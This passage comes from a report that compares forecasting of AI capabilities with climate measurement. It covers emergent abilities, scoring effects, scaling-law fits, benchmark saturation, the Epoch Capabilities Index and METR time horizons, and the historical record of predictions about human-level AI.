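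They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest. With so many tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, some combinations would probably show a jump by chance. The researchers also created jumps deliberately in image-recognition networks. The networks improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to gain an ability abruptly when they had to classify several images correctly to get any credit.

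Wei and colleagues had considered this objection and found it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. They measured the loss on the answers to six emergent tasks and saw it improve in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### Does the surprise disappear?

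Someone who uses a model to add up an invoice needs every digit to be right. A model that succeeds 60% of the time is very different for them from one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and getting more digits right doesn't help unless the whole total is correct. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* distinguishes the claim that emergent abilities appear sharply from the claim that they appear unpredictably. The arithmetic supports the first claim for users but weakens the second, because a forecaster who knew how the chance of getting each digit right would change could calculate when the model would become useful.

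This calculation is hard because a forecaster needs to know p for a model that does not exist yet, how many steps the task has, and how often one mistake leads to others or the model corrects itself. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. A small error in p also causes a proportionally larger error in the forecast when the task is longer. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.95 and it turns out to be 0.99, the forecast success rate for a ten-step task is 60% and the actual rate is 90%. For a 100-step task, the forecast is 0.6% and the actual rate is 37%.

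Scoring does not explain every jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark during training. They found that scores began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case against all-or-nothing scores but still reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements from inside small models.

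Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Their evidence is strongest for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another should still count as emergent. For forecasting, whether an ability is called emergent matters less than whether anyone could have predicted the later score from the earlier ones.

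### How multiple-choice marks lose their link to compute

A multiple-choice question has a one-letter answer, so p^10 cannot explain why scores on such questions are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

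To score a multiple-choice question, researchers start with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. They then work out the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. The score is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 if it is not. A model can therefore give the right answer a higher probability than before and still drop from 1 to 0, if the probability of a wrong option rises above it.

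| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 1% | 1% |
| Right answer's share of the four | 57% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has learned that both the right answer and answer A are plausible. It gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model did, but it loses the mark because the probability of answer A rose even more. Predicting the mark therefore also requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer.

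The 2024 study measured how closely results on each question in a school science benchmark followed compute. For the probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided this probability by the total probability of the listed options, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a continuous measure the 2023 paper had recommended, did not restore the correlation, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

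These shifts do not necessarily cancel out over hundreds of questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another can make the model lose a mark on one question and have no effect on the next, depending on how close the answers' probabilities were. The researchers suggest forecasting each wrong answer's probability separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but those of wrong answers vary so widely that nobody yet knows whether such forecasts would work.

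### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the successful forecast of the model's loss, and also a forecast of how often it would solve a set of short programming problems. OpenAI based the second forecast on how often smaller models solved the problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was close to GPT-4's actual result.

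The method avoided both difficulties above. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so there are no listed wrong answers to compete with the right one. OpenAI also used the logarithm of the success rate. The logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p, so a smooth change in p remains smooth after the conversion. But a logarithm requires a success rate above zero, and OpenAI left out the hardest problems, which its smaller models hardly ever solved. The forecast therefore shows that developers can predict improvement on tasks that models can already sometimes do, but it isn't evidence that they can predict when a model will first succeed at a task.

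The same report includes a case in which extending the trend would have failed. In a task called hindsight neglect, the model is given a bet, its odds and its outcome, and must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. Someone who accepts very favourable odds and loses has still made the right decision. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it answered nearly every question correctly.

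### Forecasts within one family of models

The usual way to predict a benchmark score has two steps. A scaling law gives the loss, and an S-shaped curve converts the loss into a score:

score = floor + range ÷ (1 + e^(k × (loss − midpoint)))

The floor is roughly the score from guessing, and the range is the difference between the floor and the highest score the curve allows. At the midpoint, the score is halfway up that range, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls.

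Hu and colleagues tested this curve on 66 tasks. They supplied each model's true loss, so any error came from converting loss to score. The curve's predictions were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The researchers then trained a small neural network to make the same forecasts from a model's scores in the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gave to about 256,000 separate words of text. The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 points.

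These errors look small partly because scores on many of the tasks varied little. The next table gives each method's skill relative to a naive rule that always predicts the task's average score in the researchers' training data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Skill of the S-shaped curve | Skill of the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | 0.39 | 0.92 |
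| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Knowing a model's exact loss hardly helped predict its scores on MMLU and BoolQ. Hu and colleagues also tried a version of their network that saw only past scores and no loss, and it did nearly as well as the full version on several benchmarks. When they gave the network the average probability of the text, which carries much the same information as the average loss, its forecasts got worse on eight of the ten benchmarks they list. Much of what can be predicted about a score seems to come from its earlier trend.

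The network's uncertainty estimates were also about right, since its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. But forecasting the rest of a training run from its first fifth means extrapolating over at most five times the compute, and the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters.

Other researchers skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Krajewski and colleagues (2026) did this using only models that already scored above chance. Choosing such models removes the hardest cases. Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined formulas for task scores more generally and found that only a minority extrapolate reliably, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026).

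### When small models score near zero

Many S-shaped curves can fit a row of scores near zero, and they rise at very different points. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, fitted an ordinary curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict the 32-billion-parameter model's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The prediction was nearly 100%, but the model scored 12%.

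Their solution was to make the test easier by degrees. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and measured how its score rose as they revealed more. Small models that had scored near zero now scored well above it. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit one S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the two:

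score depends on a × log(compute) + b × help + c

The method then sets the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do alone. For the Qwen2.5 model, the new forecast was 3.0 points off. Across three difficult benchmarks and several model families, the method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

The longest extrapolation used Delphi, a series of models built for research on scaling. A stronger model that had seen the solution helped by influencing each word the weaker model chose. The researchers used models trained with up to 10^20 operations to predict how a model with a thousand times more compute would score on a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while a forecast from an ordinary curve was 13 points too low.

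This is the best evidence so far that developers can foresee an ability before small models show it, but the larger models already existed, so nobody published these forecasts in advance. The method also needs worked solutions, which are hardest to get for tasks that no AI system can do yet. In the version without a stronger model, one forecast came from revealing part of the solution and another from hiding some of its words. On Delphi, the two had large errors in opposite directions when extrapolated beyond ten times the compute. Their average was better than either, so some of its accuracy came from errors that cancelled out, as in several climate projections of the 1970s.

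### Forecasts across different models

The studies above mostly compare large models with smaller ones from the same family, and this is the main reason published results disagree about how predictable abilities are. Developers keep the data, design and training method similar within a family, so compute explains most of the differences between its models. Models from different families differ in these other respects too.

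Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, isolated the effect of data by training two series of models with the same design and the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series had different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning tasks. Publicly available models also had different scores even when their loss on the benchmarks' text was the same. The average loss counts every word equally, while success at a task may depend on a few of them.

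The same problem appears when researchers apply a fitted formula to models from other families. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large on those models as on repeated runs of models like the ones it was fitted to.

Patel and colleagues tried to predict how 18 models from six families would rank on hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their order on the tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers then had each model read a worked solution and measured how well it predicted each next word. One useful measure was how often the model's first guess was right, with extra weight on rare words. A weighted combination of 80 such measures raised the correlation to 0.81, including on tests that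 the researchers had not used to choose the weights. Such a ranking indicates which model is likely to be better, but not what each will score. In a separate experiment, the same kind of measure roughly halved the error in forecasts of a model's accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold range of compute.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the best models do for a given amount of compute. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from many developers and, for each benchmark, drew a curve that 98% of the models should fall below. They checked the curves against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, more newer models than expected scored above the curve, because developers were getting better results from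 the same compute.

The 2-point figure describes how many models fell on the wrong side of the curve, not how far their scores were from it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers tested the curve only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so the result shows that the relationship lasted for some months, but not that it extends to larger models.

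Their data also show how much some abilities depend on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Models without post-training were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. The loss from the first stage of training therefore gives a reasonable idea of what a model knows, but a much worse idea of how well it will reason after post-training.

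### Are abilities like regional climates?

Training loss can be compared to the global average temperature, and abilities to regional climates. The comparison holds for averages, since regional fluctuations partly cancel out in the global temperature and test scores become more regular when researchers combine many of them. According to the 2024 study of multiple-choice marks, Gadre and colleagues found that year that individual tasks were hard to predict, but that averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends. But an average score is of limited use to someone who needs a model for one job, as the global temperature is to a farmer.

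Regional warming is roughly proportional to global warming, so Stouffer and Manabe could scale down the warming in their 1989 map about fivefold and still match the pattern that followed. Abilities are not proportional to training loss in this way, so the comparison fails. A model whose loss is halfway between those of a smaller and a larger model may have none of the larger model's ability, as GPT-3's arithmetic showed.

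Regional temperatures also have to average to the global temperature, and the Earth's energy balance limits that average. No similar constraint links a model's loss to its test scores. Two models with the same loss can score differently on a test, and the one with the lower score need not score higher on other tests.

After pretraining a language model, AI developers routinely train it further to improve particular abilities, such as mathematics. This post-training has no counterpart in the climate, since nobody can choose to give Kenya a larger share of the rain once the world has warmed by a certain amount. Post-training makes scores harder for outsiders to predict from the loss, but it can make them easier to predict for the developers, who know which abilities they are going to work on.

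The last difference is how well researchers can measure the role of chance. Climate modellers run the same model 40 times and see how much American winters differ between runs. AI researchers can do this with small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues used three versions of each Delphi model below the largest size, which differed only in their random starting conditions. The original series had only one version of most models, so they trained the missing ones themselves. With the extra runs, the average error of their forecasts based on help from a stronger model fell from 10.2 points to 3.3, so luck in a single run can seriously distort a forecast. But there was only one version of the largest model, and companies are unlikely to train their most expensive models several times. They can measure the spread among small models and assume that it applies to a large one, but they have no set of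 large runs to check that assumption.

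## What is measured: thermometers and benchmarks

To check a forecast, people need a measurement that means the same thing at the end of the period as at the beginning. The global temperature record, which goes back to 1850, comes close. The groups that compile it differ by less than 0.2 °C on how much the world has warmed since the late nineteenth century. AI researchers have nothing comparable, because their tests soon become too easy and some contain serious errors. Two organisations have built scales designed to outlast individual tests, but equal steps on these scales may not represent equal improvements.

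### How scientists build the temperature record

Weather stations measure air temperature a metre or two above the ground. At sea, ships and buoys mostly measure the temperature of the water near the surface, so the usual global figure mixes air and water temperatures.

Compilers first convert each reading into a difference from the normal temperature for that place and month. A mountain station is colder than one in the valley below, but both tend to have warm months at the same time, so their differences from normal are comparable. The compilers then average these differences within boxes on a map and weight each box by its area. Forster and colleagues put the warming between 1850–1900 and 2016–2025 at 1.81 °C for land and 1.03 °C for the ocean. The ocean covers about 71% of the Earth, so the global figure is

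0.71 × 1.03 + 0.29 × 1.81 = 1.26 °C

In 1850 there were few thermometers outside Europe, eastern North America and the main shipping routes. Unusually warm or cold weather tends to cover a large area, so researchers can estimate missing temperatures from surrounding measurements. NASA uses stations up to 1,200 km away. Leaving an area out amounts to assuming that it warmed as much as the rest of the world. The British record did this for many years, and it understated recent warming because it had little data from the fast-warming Arctic.

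Compilers also correct for changes in how people took measurements. If one station suddenly reads half a degree lower and its neighbours do not, someone has probably moved it or replaced the thermometer. The largest corrections are for the sea. Sailors used to haul up water in buckets, and it cooled on deck before they took its temperature, so compilers raise many readings from before the Second World War by a few tenths of a degree. The corrected record therefore shows less warming overall than the raw readings.

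Later ships measured the water they took in to cool their engines, after the engine room had slightly warmed it. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, compared ships with buoys at the same place and time and found that the ships' readings were about 0.12 °C higher on average. If the buoys' share of readings rose from 10% to 90%, the uncorrected average would fall by about 0.1 °C (0.8 × 0.12) even if the sea's temperature stayed the same. That is enough to hide about half of a typical decade's warming.

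Several groups compile global temperature records, including NASA, NOAA, the UK Met Office and the research organisation Berkeley Earth. They use many of the same readings, so their records are not fully independent, but each group chooses its own corrections and ways of filling gaps. For 2024, NOAA reported 1.46 °C of warming since 1850–1900 and Berkeley Earth reported 1.62 °C. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of how cold the nineteenth century was, and the groups' figures for warming since 1970 are closer together.

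Revisions to the temperature record are usually small. In 2021 the IPCC put the warming by 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C, and the latest versions of the same datasets give 1.08 °C. Estimates that also depend on a method of analysis can change more. For example, the IPCC originally put human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0 °C, rounded to the nearest tenth, and Forster and colleagues now put it at 1.12 °C.

### Benchmarks that become too easy

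A benchmark can distinguish between the best AI systems only while they still get some of it wrong. Once top scores are close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and researchers write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the old and new tests are not comparable, so nobody can join them into one trend. Forecasters also cannot predict scores on tests that have not been written yet.

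AI models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in little more than a year. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark, which Epoch AI (2026) describes as 50 research-level mathematics problems written by a team that included leading professors and tested by a panel of experts. By January 2026, all the models tested had together solved only 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025.

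Those two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. A model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem if the answer key is wrong. The corrections cannot explain most of such a large rise, but they make it less certain how performance changed between the two scores.

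SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software, has flaws that push scores in both directions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

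Even a sound benchmark can give the same model very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can figure out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to show it each puzzle, carry out its moves and manage its record of what has happened. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. The standard harness allows fairer comparisons between models, but the other may better show what OpenAI's customers can achieve. A forecast of 80% would have been too high or too low, depending on the harness.

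### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to compare models without relying on one benchmark. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula, which can be written as

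score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. An early model and a recent one can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as scores from models in between link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

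A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so it adds fewer percentage points as the score approaches 100%.

Epoch AI chose the numbers on the ECI by convention. It first gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, a score of 2.7, then rescaled the index so that the same model scored 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean twice the ability of 75, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A degree Celsius is the same size everywhere on the thermometer, but ECI points are equal in size only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that they do, and argues that if they don't, the index can rank models but cannot measure the distances between them.

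Benchmark designers add to the problem by writing tests to suit the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while new tests covered a narrower range of ability, scores could still rise steadily. The formula can separate these effects only if we assume that all the curves have the same shape.

This matters when people use the index to measure the speed of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That means the pace of progress nearly doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as one lower down. The index is more reliable for predicting benchmark scores, which Epoch AI says it does well.

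### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's scale, which uses human working time instead of arbitrary points. It combines three sets of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for the best models of 2025. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and some of the longest take a full working day.

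METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (Two people who needed two hours and eight hours would give a task length of four hours.) It then runs the AI system six times on each task and checks the results. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

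success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 80% horizon, minutes |
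|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice that of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only 6% longer. METR reports that the two measures have risen at similar rates over several years, but someone comparing two particular models could reach quite different conclusions depending on which measure they used.

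### Why the top of METR's scale is unreliable

The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few hard enough tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model still succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data to estimate where success falls to 50%. Similarly, when a pupil gets nearly everything right on an exam, her teacher can't tell how much harder an exam she could pass.

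In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Since adding an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Changes in method have also moved the values. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That reduction was small compared with the uncertainty for Opus 4.6, but large compared with the 0.01 °C revision to the temperature for 2011–2020.

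A new set of tasks had a larger effect. METR (2026) reported that its January update, which also changed the testing software, lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The ratios of GPT-5's horizon to those of the two GPT-4 versions therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6. Climate scientists could compare ships with buoys because both measured the same water, but two sets of tasks can require different skills, so no single correction converts horizons from one set to the other.

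Models also reach the ceiling of other tests of this kind. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated these tasks, and the researchers could only place its 50% horizon between eight minutes and one hour.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, which costs more than automatic marking and leaves room for disagreement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's November results, says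 that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What an hour of human work means

METR's task lengths depend on who does the work. Its contractors know less about a project than someone already familiar with it, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a program must be able to mark the answers. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. It also expects horizons to vary between fields by several orders of magnitude.

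Data from AI companies support this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The exact factors are uncertain because he adjusted OpenAI's figure and estimated the benchmark horizon from ECI scores, so his comparison has the weaknesses of both scales. But even if the gap were much smaller, METR's hours would not correspond to hours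 of ordinary work.

### A zero, a unit and a fixed meaning

Unlike the ECI, a time horizon has a zero and a familiar unit, but equal differences in hours don't represent equal improvements in ability. If they did, Lewis points out, Opus 4.6 would have brought more progress in three months (7.1 hours) than all earlier AI development had brought by the release of Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours). Most people therefore count doublings. A scale of doublings has no zero, because doubling zero minutes still gives zero.

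Each doubling in task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

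Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. In the nineteenth century, thermodynamics gave physicists a definition of temperature that does not depend on any particular liquid. Lewis suggests that AI researchers may need an equivalent theory of intelligence before they can measure it in equal units.

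A forecaster could still use a less fundamental scale if researchers kept it stable. They would need to hold the tasks, harness and marking rules constant, keep the problems out of training data, and include tasks far beyond current models' abilities. If they had to change a test, they could run a range of old and new models on both versions, and several organisations could repeat the measurements. AI researchers can also give an old model a new test if its developer has kept it available, whereas climate scientists cannot go back and measure the air of 1900 again.

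OpenAI has proposed a different kind of measure, perplexity. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity would have a clear unit and would not need harder questions every year if it were measured on a fixed text that no model has seen in training. Companies that split text into tokens differently would first have to convert their figures to a common unit, such as loss per character.

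Lewis compares measures like perplexity to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Outsiders could use a long record of perplexity to check forecasts of loss, but not forecasts of the work models can do.

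## How AI forecasts have turned out

Several AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated future progress, while people who forecast AI test scores in 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated it. The record also depends on what people were forecasting. Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead were far off in 2022 but mostly close in 2025. In a large tournament that looked two to three years ahead, forecasters thought it unlikely that AI systems would do as well as they did. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive have the weakest record, because the early dates passed without it and nobody can check the later ones yet.

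### Dates for human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would take seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, 40 years after the talk (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

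Simon and Newell based their predictions on what a few programs could already do. One found proofs of mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few", but he expected the same methods to work soon on problems that people solve by judgement. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

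In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Even on this milder reading, his forecast for 1980 was much too optimistic.

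In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970, he had pushed his estimate back 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the famous quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Many computer scientists were more cautious than the quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Even so, more than half expected such computers by about 2022, which was too early.

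*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that it would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those forecasts had been for a similar number of years ahead. One explanation is that a researcher who predicts AI in 20 years seems to be working on something important, and will probably retire before anyone can prove the forecast wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

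They had expected a poor record, because experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades. Progress is also easier to predict when it needs only work and money than when it depends on a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long a large job will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

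Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts, so a few people appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so these figures do not show that the specialists knew more.

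### One year ahead: the jump on MATH

Forecasters get quicker feedback from contests with short deadlines. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting website Metaculus ran one with the AI Index, which tracks data on AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions and had an average Brier score of 0.146. On a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If all the questions were yes-or-no, the participants' average score was about 42% lower than that of someone who always answers 50% (1 − 0.146 ÷ 0.25). But many of the questions were still open, and those that close early may be easier than the rest.

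In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH benchmark of competition problems, set up a contest with prize money on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual best was 50.3%. On the exam questions of MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached about 68%. They had thought scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was also slightly faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of how well models classify images altered to fool them.

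The record score on MATH rose from about 7% to 50% on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, when the developers of a language model called Minerva published its score. If they had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. This one miss is therefore poor evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI.

It is better evidence that they did not expect large jumps. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, but other forecasters without that limit were also surprised. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% that year, but Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022. When the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, the best score was 6.9% and researchers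 had tried only a few models. As with the small Qwen2.5 models on AIME problems, results so close to zero gave little indication of when scores would rise.

Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 with those of several groups. The best MATH score was 69.6%. He had given a 41% chance to a result below that, and a 66% chance to a result below the actual MMLU score, so neither outcome was a surprise. The combined forecast of Metaculus users did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two advances already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

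Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several improvements that might together add 14 points to the MATH score, and it rose by 18. Most of the improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data. How accurate his forecast looked also depended on the rules, which barred models from using a calculator. A reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since scored 84.3% with a tool that let it run code.

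### Several years ahead: the tournament of 2022

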